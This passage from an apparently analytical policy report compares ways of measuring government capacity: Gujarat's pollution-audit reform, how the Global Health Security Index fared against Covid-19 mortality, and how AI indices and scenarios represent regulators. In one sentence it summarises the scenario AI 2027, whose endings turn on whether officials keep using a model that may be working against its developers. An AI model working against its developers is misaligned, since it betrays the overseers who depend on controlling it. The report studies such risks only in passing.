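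The audit reform did better than extra inspections on average pollution but not on compliance. Extra inspections may have brought some plants just under the legal limit, while honest audits made the worst polluters cut back, though not necessarily to the limit. Which policy looks better therefore depends on the outcome measured. For public health, the amount of pollution probably matters more than the number of plants that narrowly comply.

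The evidence that one policy cut pollution more than the other is weaker than it looks from the two results separately. The estimated effects differ by about 0.19 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the reform made auditors more honest is much stronger.

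The audit reform raised an input as well as changing incentives, because the flat fee was nearly double the usual price. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat checks, since auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to their clients. They introduced the changes together, so they cannot separate the effects experimentally. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

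Both experiments took place under a regulator that could punish polluting factories. Accurate reports give a factory a reason to pollute less only if the expected penalty is higher than the cost of cleaning up. In a state where nobody acted on the reports, the same reform might have made them accurate without reducing pollution.

### What a count of checks should include

A count of visits, audits or tests is a weak measure of capacity unless the office also shows how it chose what to check and whether the results were true. The office can report the checks its staff targeted separately from those assigned at random. Someone independent can also repeat a sample of the checks and publish how often the results agree.

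An office still needs some random checks to estimate how common violations are, even though such checks did little to reduce pollution in Gujarat. Random checks can also reveal offenders nobody suspected. An office that uses most of its visits for enforcement and a few for measurement should report the two separately. Otherwise, a target for total inspections will encourage it to do more of whichever kind is easier.

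A check is also of little use if the checker has a reason to hide violations. In the old audit market, an auditor that reported violations risked losing its client, so even a long run of clean reports was weak evidence of compliance. When a regulator counts checks done by third parties, it matters whether the company being checked could have dismissed the checker or withheld payment.

### Few developers and fast-changing models

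Gujarat has 20,000 plants, but frontier AI has far fewer regulated firms, so an AI office can contact every major developer and doesn't need local knowledge to decide which ones to visit. It still has to choose which models to examine, which dangers to look for and how long to let each test run. Poor choices, such as setting a token limit too low to show what a model can do, can waste as much effort as inspecting clean factories.

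Knowledge about a factory also lasts longer than knowledge about a model. A textile plant that polluted last year will probably have much the same boilers this year. An AI office's understanding of where a developer's models are dangerous can go out of date with the next release, so past evaluations are a less reliable guide to where to look. Staff have to keep learning, and a count of completed tests does not measure whether they do.

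Gujarat's engineers could also return within weeks, sample the same outlet with the same method and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. Many dangerous AI capabilities have no equivalent limit, and a test result depends on the tools, instructions and computing power that the evaluator gives the model. To repeat a test fairly, an independent team would need the same version of the model and a full record of the original set-up.

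Random repeat checks could still work if the office sampled tests instead of companies. Checking 20% of five developers means checking one, and the other four have little reason to worry once they know which one it is. But each developer runs many tests, and an office with access to the models and records could rerun a random selection of each developer's tests.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and learning how a developer's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues expect this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing, where they suggest assigning auditors for more than a year. They also note that in markets with only a few large auditors, each has more reason to protect its reputation, which may encourage honesty even when clients choose their auditors. But they warn that even very concentrated markets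 in the United States have not produced reliable reports without oversight. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would be easier to copy, because it requires neither many evaluators nor a stable technology.

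## Pandemic preparedness scores and the test of Covid-19

No AI office has yet faced a crisis big enough to show whether its budget and staff predict how well it would cope, but health authorities faced one in 2020. In October 2019, two American organisations had released the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. Because the scores came before Covid-19, researchers could check directly whether they predicted how well countries handled the pandemic.

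### Plans, laws and public documents

The Index came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, most of them yes-or-no, and combined the answers into six category scores. A panel of 21 experts decided how much each category counted.

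| Category | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | laboratory safety rules, vaccination rates |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | laboratories, trained epidemiologists |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | emergency plans, exercises, public communication |
| Health system | 16.7% | doctors and nurses, hospital facilities |
| International norms | 15.8% | treaties, published assessments, financing |
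| Risk environment | 12.8% | government effectiveness, public confidence, armed conflict |

The researchers used only public material, such as laws, policy documents and government websites, so anyone can check a score. But a country that kept its biosecurity rules secret could lose points for it. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that public documents rarely record how long a government takes to respond after it identifies an emergency. This gap is serious because infections that double every three days grow about 25-fold during a two-week delay.

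Most of the Index's questions asked whether a country had something, such as a plan, a law or a laboratory, though it also included vaccination rates, which are closer to results. Its stated priority was capacities that countries had tested, yet the item on exercises made up only 13.7% of the response category, or 2.6% of the total. Another question asked whether a country required its emergency operations centre to hold a yearly drill, but not how the drill went.

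The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, followed by the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). The average was 40.2. New Zealand tied for 35th place with 54.0, and Iceland came 58th with 46.3. The United States also had the highest score for detection, 98.2, while New Zealand got 36.7. The United Kingdom scored highest for rapid response.

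The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that the United States received a zero for public confidence in government. This hardly affected the country's total score, because public confidence was one of five items in a group worth 2.4% of the Index.

### More preparation, more deaths

The two top-ranked countries did badly. By late 2021 more than 700,000 Americans had died, the highest toll in the world, according to *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021). Britain had seven times the 20,000 deaths its chief scientific adviser had suggested would be a "good outcome". Total deaths make large countries look worse, but the first studies of deaths per person were also unfavourable to the Index.

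Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected high-scoring countries to detect their first case sooner and to have fewer deaths. But Global Health Security index scores had a weak positive correlation (0.31) with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO), had the same problem, with a correlation of 0.37.

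*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) covered only OECD members, most of which are rich. The sample had 36 countries, according to *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index*, and their scores on the Index did not match their performance. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports that Baum and colleagues found the Index also had poor predictive value across all 195 countries.

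The result depended heavily on when researchers counted deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the major EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, with higher-scoring countries having lower death rates. The results of studies that stopped in the summer of 2020 may partly reflect which countries the virus reached first.

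### Trust and infections in 177 countries

A much larger study in the *Lancet*, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It looked separately at infections per person, which reflect how well a country stopped the virus from spreading, and at the share of infected people who died. It used figures that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had corrected for under-reporting.

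Bollyky and colleagues first estimated what each country's infections and death rate among infected people would have been with average values for factors that governments cannot easily change. These factors included season, altitude and national income for infections, and age and income for the death rate. The researchers then compared the remaining differences between countries with 28 other measures, one at a time.

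Neither the Index nor any of its six categories had a meaningful association with infections or with the share of infected people who died. Nor did hospital beds or health spending. Trust in government, by contrast, explained 7.4% of the variation in infections, and trust in other people explained 16.5%. If these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%.

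The study was not designed to separate the effect of trust from the effects of lower corruption and inequality, and people in countries with less of both also tend to trust each other more. Trust was not associated with the share of infected people who died, and about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with trust included. Still, Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries. Hospital beds also mattered in those countries, but only until new variants appeared in late 2020.

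### How two corrections reversed the result

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) found that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths across 183 countries, the opposite of what the early studies concluded.

Instead of reported Covid-19 deaths, they used IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. They then allowed for age by calculating

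mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US Covid-19 death rate at age i × number of people of age i)

The ratio's denominator is the number of people a country would have lost if its residents had died at American rates for their age. A ratio above 1 means that the country lost more people than this.

This can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two countries each have 10 million people. At the reference rates, Covid-19 kills 0.5 in every 1,000 people under 65 and 10 in every 1,000 aged 65 or over.

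| | High score, older population | Low score, younger population |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Share recorded as Covid-19 | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths | 16,200 | 3,000 |
| Expected deaths at reference rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.54 |

By reported deaths, the high-scoring country did more than five times as badly as the low-scoring one. Counting excess deaths instead removes most of that gap, because the low-scoring country had not reported four-fifths of its deaths. The high-scoring country still lost 20% more people, but it had four times as many elderly residents. After adjustment for age, the low-scoring country did about twice as badly.

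Ledesma and colleagues cite research showing that countries with weak testing and surveillance commonly undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 to 100, so a recording rate of 20% is not extreme. Early death counts therefore rose with the effort put into finding deaths, as counts of AI incidents do today. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* supports this explanation. It found that detection stood out among the Index's categories as a predictor of excess deaths missing from official Covid-19 figures.

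In the real data, the correlation between preparedness scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. When Ledesma and colleagues held national income constant, a score 5 points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma et al., 2024) applied both corrections in turn. It estimated how the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case changed with each 10% step up the Index, holding income constant. The reported death rate rose by 3%. The rate corrected for missing deaths fell by 7%, and the rate also adjusted for age fell by 10%. The sign changed as expected, but the final estimate only just reached statistical significance.

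### Disputed death estimates and national income

The 2023 result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the WHO or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. They point out that both rely more heavily on reported deaths, so both may still miss many deaths in countries with poor records. But IHME fills the gaps with a statistical model that predicts under-reporting from other facts about a country, so some of the link between weak institutions and high mortality could come from the model itself. The dispute is hard to settle for countries that never recorded most of their deaths.

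The treatment of national income probably explains part of the disagreement with the *Lancet* study. Rich countries tend to score higher on the Index and have other advantages in a pandemic, such as earlier access to vaccines. Better data cannot explain the disagreement, because the *Lancet* study also used IHME figures and adjusted for age and under-reporting.

Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infections and death rates for income, but not the preparedness scores they compared with them. This can hide part of a real effect, because the adjustment may have removed some of the benefit of preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues put the score and income into the same regression, which is fairer. However, they describe their control only as GDP per person, while the *Lancet* team used its logarithm, which treats a doubling of income the same in poor and rich countries. According to *Covid-19 related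 excess mortality*, excess mortality falls as income rises, but the curve may flatten among the richest countries. A straight-line control would not capture that flattening, so some of the benefit of being rich could be wrongly attributed to the Index.

Dieleman, Hulland, Bollyky and colleagues argued in the title of a 2024 article that such assessments "must properly account for national income". Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2024) replied that June. Their other 2024 paper did use the logarithm of income, and the association barely held.

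Independent checks are also valuable because several of the paper's eight authors had helped to make the Index. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell had co-led it, and Scott Dowell and David Blazes had sat on its expert panel. The main analysis used the 2021 edition, which had grown to 171 questions, including new ones on misinformation and on scaling up tests, according to the GHS Index website. Hindsight is less of a concern, however, because the results with the 2019 edition were nearly identical.

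Boyd, Baker and Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, have since run a test that meets some of these objections. Their December 2025 study, which they summarise in *The Global Health Security Index*, used the 2019 scores, age-adjusted excess deaths and the logarithm of income. They also controlled for corruption and analysed islands separately, because islands could close their borders more easily.

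Outside the islands, higher scores predicted lower mortality. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. In the 47 islands, the score made no meaningful difference, and average mortality was less than a third of the level elsewhere. This is the best evidence in the Index's favour, but the death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME coordinates, so the question about modelled deaths remains.

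Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) largely avoided that question in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores again went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect a country's broader strengths. The study shows that the Index is a poor guide to which of two similarly rich countries will cope better. Preparedness may still help, since splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect.

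### Bad data, wrong measures or unused capacity?

Bad data explain why higher scores were at first associated with higher mortality. The correlation changed direction when researchers counted missing deaths, adjusted for age and waited longer, and there is a clear reason for each of these changes. Even with better data, the Index was not a good predictor, since a correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for only about 15% of the variation in mortality.

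Part of this weakness comes from what the Index measured. In the 2023 study, the risk environment had a correlation of −0.59 with mortality, the strongest of the six categories, although the experts had given it the lowest weight. Government effectiveness, a single item in that category, had a correlation of −0.60, stronger than that of the whole Index. Hanson and Sigman's broad measure of state capacity, which also draws on expert ratings, is closer to this item than to a list of laboratories and emergency plans.

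More specialised capacities still seem to matter. Ledesma and colleagues tested each category in a separate regression, so their results cannot show which categories matter with the others held constant. Jang and colleagues put all six into one regression for 2021, and detection and the risk environment both predicted lower mortality. Laboratories and epidemiologists are largely inputs, which suggests that inputs have some value.

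The evidence also does not show that outputs would have predicted mortality better. The Index's item on exercises had no significant correlation with mortality, and the item on emergency operations had almost none. These are crude measures, since a country could get credit for holding an exercise that went badly. None of these studies tested a score based on how quickly and how well countries had handled earlier outbreaks.

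The case that leaders failed to use their capacity is strongest for the United States. It had the world's best detection score, but early rules kept laboratories from deploying tests quickly. States adopted different policies, and officials gave mixed messages. Ledesma and colleagues rank its age-adjusted mortality 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were among the four countries with the lowest mortality, although two of them had modest scores.

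All three are islands, which gave them an option most countries lacked, but Britain is an island too. Boyd and colleagues link low mortality to governments that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, so being an island helped most where governments used it for that purpose.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, offer a more general defence of the scores. They argue that capacity is necessary but not sufficient, because a country also needs competent leaders and public trust. They cite Fukuyama, who made a similar point in 2020. They add that the scores were meant to find gaps for governments and donors to fill, not to predict deaths. This is a fair defence of using the scores to decide where a donor should build a laboratory, but it doesn't support using such scores to forecast how a state will perform.

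The general argument has two problems. First, Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries with low scores and low rates of infection and death, which is evidence that high scores were not necessary either. Second, it is easy to call a government badly led after many people have died. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between ratings of government effectiveness and infections, although Ledesma and colleagues found a strong link between such ratings and deaths.

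Unused capacity therefore explains the American failure well, but it is not yet proven as a rule across countries. Bad data explain why the correlation's sign was reversed, and the Index's focus on what health authorities possess partly explains why the remaining correlation was weak. Predicting which governments will use their capacity would require records of how fast they acted in smaller outbreaks and realistic drills. Public documents seldom contain such records, as the Index's developers knew.

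## Why scenarios and forecasts rely on countable inputs

The Global Health Security Index gave countries credit mostly for what they possessed, such as plans, laws and laboratories. Among documents about the future of AI, four measurement frameworks similarly count mostly laws and strategies, while three sets of scenarios hardly measure governments at all. Both the frameworks and the scenarios make little use of regulators' budgets or staff.

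### How seven documents represent governance

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that policymakers can use to test their plans. The futures differ on six "critical uncertainties", which are very important factors that could go either way: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and global cooperation. Each gets a score from 1 to 5 on a scale with both ends described. A 5 for security means that AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, and that misuse is less frequent and severe. This is an outcome, because governments, companies and luck could all contribute to it. A 5 for cooperation means that nations agree on shared standards, whether or not they can enforce them. AISI helped to produce the scenarios, but its own strength is not one of the six uncertainties.

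The scenarios do include judgements about state capacity. In one, the US government uses a range of policy tools to control the leading AI companies. In another, Western regulations have little effect on Chinese systems. But these judgements have no score, so a reader who disagrees has no number to adjust.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), defines four scenarios by how far AI advances on nine scales of ability, from language to robotics. It gives detailed figures for AI companies' inputs. For example, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The paper covers regulation and policy in a short passage alongside economic conditions and public opinion, and leaves the direction and size of their effects uncertain.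 That is reasonable in a paper about technical progress, but a government that uses it for planning will find no figures for regulators, although it will find them for electricity.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, also gives figures for compute and for how much AI speeds up AI research. Its two endings diverge when a committee of officials and company executives decides whether to keep using a model that may be working against its developers. The scenario does not derive this decision from any measure of the government's strength.

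Indices measure more than scenarios and forecasts do because they have to produce a score. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks 195 countries by how far their governments can harness AI to benefit the public. That is different from whether they can restrain a dangerous model. One of the index's six groups of indicators, "policy capacity", comes close to state capacity. It covers whether a government can design and implement AI policies and whether it assigns resources to them.

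*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries. A country gets 100 points for having a national AI strategy and zero for having none. All 40 countries had one, so this indicator did not distinguish between them. A country also gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law that is in force, and 50 for one that is only a published draft or has not yet taken effect. Another indicator is whether the country has a body responsible for governing AI, so an office with five staff counts the same as one with 500.

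Changes in written policy can move a country's rank. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China, mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation. Zeng and colleagues, who work at institutes in Beijing, cite the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety as an example. The repeal was a real change in policy, but the score would have dropped just as far if American officials had never acted on the order.

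The AGILE Index also has a group of indicators called "AI Governance Effectiveness", a name that suggests a measure of results. The group includes school mathematics scores, Google searches about AI, public trust in AI companies, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of open models released. None of these measures anything a regulator did. High-income countries averaged 58 points for governance instruments and 43 for effectiveness, while the other countries averaged 38 and 46. These averages are poor evidence that AI laws do not work, because positive public attitudes to AI raise the effectiveness score, and people in countries such as China and Indonesia are more positive about AI than Americans or Swedes are.

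GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a framework for judging how well the United States competes in AI. It lists about 70 example indicators of governance, and none counts inspections, evaluations, investigations or penalties. Many record whether a law or policy exists, on subjects from public procurement to Indigenous languages, and others are opinion scores. GAO warns that the number of AI laws does not show whether they achieve their purpose, and that having a strategy does not show whether it is effective.

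GAO offers some exceptions. It suggests compliance with laws and standards as a sign of responsible practice, although its list of governance indicators has no measure of compliance. Its economic indicators include two measures of how a public body performs: the average number of days a patent office takes to approve an application, and a score for postal reliability. These measures exist partly because patent offices and postal services, unlike AI regulators, handle huge numbers of similar items.

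The clearest exception is *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which says that commitments are not enough. It collects evidence that governments carry out their policies and deducts points from governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks. Even with this deduction, a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other parts of the index, according to its results report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

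The table sorts the main variables. It groups strategies with laws because both can exist without anyone acting on them, even though a strategy is a plan rather than a power.

| Source | What represents governance | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | security and global cooperation, scored 1 to 5 | outcomes, set by judgement |
| Government Office for Science | governments' power over AI companies | unmeasured judgement |
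| Hobbs and colleagues | regulation and policy | unmeasured judgement |
| *AI 2027* | an oversight committee's decision | unmeasured judgement |
| Iida and colleagues | resources assigned to AI policy | input |
| Iida and colleagues | governance principles and structures | mostly formal powers and plans |
| Iida and colleagues | delivery of online public services | output, but not of a regulator |
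| Zeng and colleagues | laws, strategies and governing bodies | formal powers and plans |
| Zeng and colleagues | public attitudes, research, open models | social and technical conditions |
| GAO | laws, strategies and governing bodies | formal powers and plans |
| GAO | government spending on AI | input |
| Adeleke and colleagues | existence and quality of policies | formal powers and plans |
| Adeleke and colleagues | evidence that governments implement them | output |

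Only two of the seven sources clearly use money as an indicator, and both use money for AI in general rather than for overseeing it. Budgets matter much more in news stories that compare the testing offices and in advocates' proposals for those offices. The complaint that people judge governments by inputs is therefore fair when applied to journalists and campaigners. The indices make a slightly different mistake: they treat a law as if it were an activity. The two habits have mostly the same causes.

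### Budgets have a unit and a date

A legislature sets a budget every year and usually publishes it. Figures on outputs are much harder to obtain. AISI has not defined what counts as a test, the American centre has stopped publishing, and the EU AI Office has no fines to count. Anyone comparing the three therefore has to use the figures that are available, such as budgets.

Inputs are only comparatively easy to count. One expert told GAO that complete data on government AI spending can be difficult to find, because a single country's figures may be spread across several documents and may not list AI separately. A loan can also make the total unclear, as it does for the American centre. Comparing the three offices is harder still because the figures have no common unit: two are in dollars and pounds, and the European one is a headcount.

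The problem is worse for secretive governments. Iida and colleagues rank China eighth but believe its true position is higher, because outsiders can learn little about government projects and how widely they are used. They can still report that the Chinese state has put more than $140 billion into its semiconductor fund. The AGILE Index ranks China first. The two indices measure different things, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about using either as a measure of the Chinese state.

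Laws are even easier to count than money, since one researcher can confirm online that a law exists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that more countries have AI strategies and that American states passed a record number of AI-related bills, but such totals tend to rise whether or not enforcement increases.

Asking governments directly can produce better information, but they may not answer. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* uses a survey that covers both oversight bodies and how far governments use AI in their work. Its 2025 scores have no data for Germany or the United States because neither took part. A budget comparison would have included the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

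### Questions that someone can settle

Forecasters have another reason to prefer inputs, because a forecast can be scored only if people can tell afterwards whether it was right. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Peter Scoblic discuss the resulting conflict between rigour and relevance in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017). Questions precise enough to score easily are often too narrow to settle a policy argument, and the questions people argue about are usually too vague to score.

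Three questions about the American testing centre illustrate the conflict:

- Will Congress give it at least $20 million for fiscal 2027?
- Will it test at least 80% of the frontier models that American companies release in 2027?
- Will the US government be able to control dangerous models in 2030?

Anyone can answer the first question by reading the spending law. Answering the second requires a list of frontier models, a definition of a test and access to the centre's records. The third question is the one that matters, but people could still disagree about its answer in 2031.

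Bayes' rule gives a way to measure relevance, by calculating how much an answer should change someone's opinion on the big question:

P(capable | yes) = P(yes | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(yes)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief that the government will be capable in 2030. The other figures below are also invented.

| | Chance of "yes" if capable | Chance of "yes" if not | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
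|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget reaches $20 million | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Centre tests 80% of models | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

The answer to the budget question would change the forecaster's estimate by about five percentage points, compared with more than 20 for the testing question. A forecasting tournament would still have to choose the budget question, because nobody outside the government could determine the answer to the testing question.

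Tetlock's remedy is to ask several small questions that together help answer the large one. For the American centre, these might cover its budget, whether it has a permanent director and whether companies credit it with finding flaws in their models. This works only if the answers provide different information. A forecaster who already knows the budget learns little from the headcount, since the two usually rise together.

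The need for a checkable answer is a better explanation of why forecasts rely on countable inputs than of why scenarios do. The British and OECD scenarios give no probabilities, and nobody will score them for accuracy, so they could include variables that are hard to measure. The British team rated AI security by judgement and could have rated state capacity the same way.

### Data that somebody else has already collected

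In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international bodies built indicators of human rights, violence against women and human trafficking. She found that people who design indicators tend to use existing data, a pattern she calls data inertia, because new data are slow and expensive to collect. As a result, the indicators leave out whatever nobody has counted.

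AI indices fit her description well. GAO took its example indicators from seven existing frameworks, including a 2019 report on global competitiveness that predates all of the AI testing offices. Zeng and colleagues use older international scores for governance, human development, cybersecurity and online services to measure a country's general readiness to govern, and a 2022 IBM survey to measure businesses' willingness to adopt AI.

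Two indices that borrow from the same source can agree without confirming each other. For instance, GAO's list and the AGILE Index both draw on standard ratings of government effectiveness. If those ratings are too generous to a country, the mistake will appear in both. GAO warns that overlapping measures can give too much weight to one aspect of a country's performance, and that some sources over-represent the United States.

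Scenario writers can also carry variables over from one edition to the next. The Government Office for Science reviewed the uncertainties it had chosen in 2023, decided that they still covered the main issues and broadly kept them, though it rewrote all the evidence behind them. But in 2023 AISI was new and almost no government could test a frontier model, so there was little reason to include how well governments do it.

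GAO suggests checking a proxy, a measure that stands in for something else, by seeing how closely it correlates with other evidence. This is good advice for patents or job advertisements, but with three young testing offices and few outputs, nobody can yet check whether budgets are a good proxy for the capacity to govern frontier AI.

### What a minister can change

GAO separates indicators into drivers, which cause or enable a result, and signals, which show progress towards it. Research spending is a driver, for example, and patents are a signal. GAO tells analysts to use drivers when they develop policy options, because a government can act on a driver directly.

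Advocates also focus on countable inputs. The Institute for Progress worked out what the American centre would cost, and eight European think tanks asked for 160 staff. Iida and colleagues name dedicated AI funding as something many countries still lack. All of them are addressing people who can approve funding or posts. A campaign for better judgement among evaluators would be harder to run, and ministers would be unable to announce that it had succeeded.

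That is a good reason to put inputs in a proposal, but using the same number as a forecast is a problem. Calling a budget a driver assumes that more money will produce more of the desired work, which is what a forecaster needs to find out. In Gujarat, doubling inspections achieved almost nothing, although inspections would have looked like a driver of cleaner air.

### Leaving the government out on purpose

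The British scenarios exclude intervention by the UK government because departments use them to compare policies. If a scenario already included strict British regulation, departments could not use it to judge whether such regulation was worth adopting.

This is a sound reason to leave out policy, but capacity is different. Suppose a department wants to test a rule that developers must let AISI examine every model before release. In the scenario called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and the United States controls access to the leading systems. Whether the rule helps depends on whether Britain can make American companies obey it, which the scenario does not specify. The department could run the test twice, once assuming the government can enforce the rule and once assuming it cannot.

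Scenario writers also have to limit the number of variables, because each uncertainty with two extremes doubles the number of combinations. The first British set had five of these uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones to reach 13, and experts then voted for five. Six uncertainties give 64 combinations, and adding state capacity as a seventh would give 128. The team would need a strong reason to add it, although the 2026 set did separate job losses from adoption.

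The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites uncertainty about geopolitics and governance as one reason historical analogies are of limited use, and it relied partly on expert judgement for its AI scenarios. Experts may well judge better than a poor formula, but a judgement about governments that is made only within the narrative is hard to challenge, because readers cannot see how much depends on it.

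### Inputs are known before the story begins

A stronger reason than convenience for using inputs is that a scenario has to start from facts known now, while an office's future output depends on how the scenario unfolds. The office may have little to do if AI progress slows and few dangerous models appear, but it could be overwhelmed if progress accelerates. Its starting budget and staff are the same in either case.

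The argument is right about future output. Imagine two offices, one able to test 20 models a year and the other 40.

| | 12 dangerous models appear | 50 dangerous models appear |
|---|---|---|
| Office that can test 20 | tests 12 | tests 20 |
| Office that can test 40 | tests 12 | tests 40 |

In the quiet future both offices produce 12, although one could produce twice as much as the other. A scenario writer who assumed a fixed output of 12 for each would badly misjudge the busy future. The writer needs each office's maximum, 20 or 40, and cannot infer it from the budget either, because two offices with the same money can have very different maximums.

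Past output can also inform a scenario, and it is as knowable in advance as a budget. A scenario that begins in 2027 can use AISI's record of published evaluations and the length of ENISA's wait for Mythos. The writer would have to ask how the conditions behind these results might change, as they would with a budget.

Inputs also change in response to events. Within a year the British government went from planning to cut AISI's budget to promising to increase it, and Congress gave the SEC more money after the Enron scandal. Fixing regulators' budgets for 2026 to 2030 in a scenario therefore requires a prediction about politics, which would probably be poor if the scenario included a disaster.

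The argument therefore justifies recording inputs at the start of a scenario, but not using them alone or holding them constant while everything else changes. Knowing a number early is useful only if it helps to predict something. Securities regulators' staff and budgets were somewhat related to market size, but the pandemic scores were a weak guide even though they were available in advance.

### Governance in climate scenarios

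Climate researchers have done more than AI forecasters to include governance in their scenarios. They share five storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, about how the world might develop this century. The pathways include figures for population, education and income, but the original storylines described institutions only in words, such as "effective" or "weak". Like the British AI scenarios, the pathways leave out new policies on the problem being studied, so that researchers can add policies and compare the results.

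In *Governance in socioeconomic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (2020), Marina Andrijevic and three co-authors turned those words into numerical projections up to 2100. They used the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys and expert ratings of matters such as corruption and the rule of law. They estimated how countries' ratings had varied with income, education and the gender gap in education, then applied that relationship to each pathway's existing projections of income and education.

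To illustrate such a projection with invented numbers, suppose past data imply that a country's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 rises by 0.04 each time income doubles, and by 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of the population with higher education. In one pathway, income doubles twice by 2100 and the share with higher education grows by 20 points, so the rating rises by 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. In a pathway where income and education stagnate, the rating barely changes.

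On the pathway with the most rivalry between nations, 30% of the world's people would still live in countries with weak governance in 2050, while on the most sustainable pathway weak governance would almost disappear. Andrijevic and her co-authors used the projections to estimate how well countries could adapt to climate change, and found limits even on the optimistic pathways that would not have appeared in a model that assumed good government everywhere.

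The method leaves out most of politics. A coup, a war or a leader who dismantles the civil service can ruin a government within a few years while income and education hardly change. In the projections, income affects governance, but bad governance cannot reduce income, because the pathways fix income in advance. The ratings are also partly opinions, so if experts tend to assume that rich countries are well run, the projections will repeat that assumption for the rest of the century.

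In its present form, the method would be almost useless for AI. It needs decades of ratings for many countries, and only a few AI testing offices exist, all of them recent. Income and education change little in four years, so the projections for 2030 would look much like today's ratings. The United States and Britain would also get similar scores, although their governments responded to Mythos in very different ways. Nobody could have predicted from a rating for a whole country that the American centre would stop publishing or that the Commerce Department would force a model off the market.

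AI scenario writers could still copy the practice of giving governance a value in every scenario. The value could be a rough guess at, for example, how many weeks a government waits for access to a new model, as long as it appears next to the compute figures and readers can change it.

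## Giving every state the same task, and an indicator set for frontier AI

Governments are hard to compare partly because they have different work to do. Tasks vary a great deal even within one government, according to a 2025 LSE USAPP blog article that introduces performance estimates for 135 US federal agencies. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every government the same task. *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (Chong, La Porta and colleagues, 2014) used a postal task.

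### Ten letters to each of 159 countries

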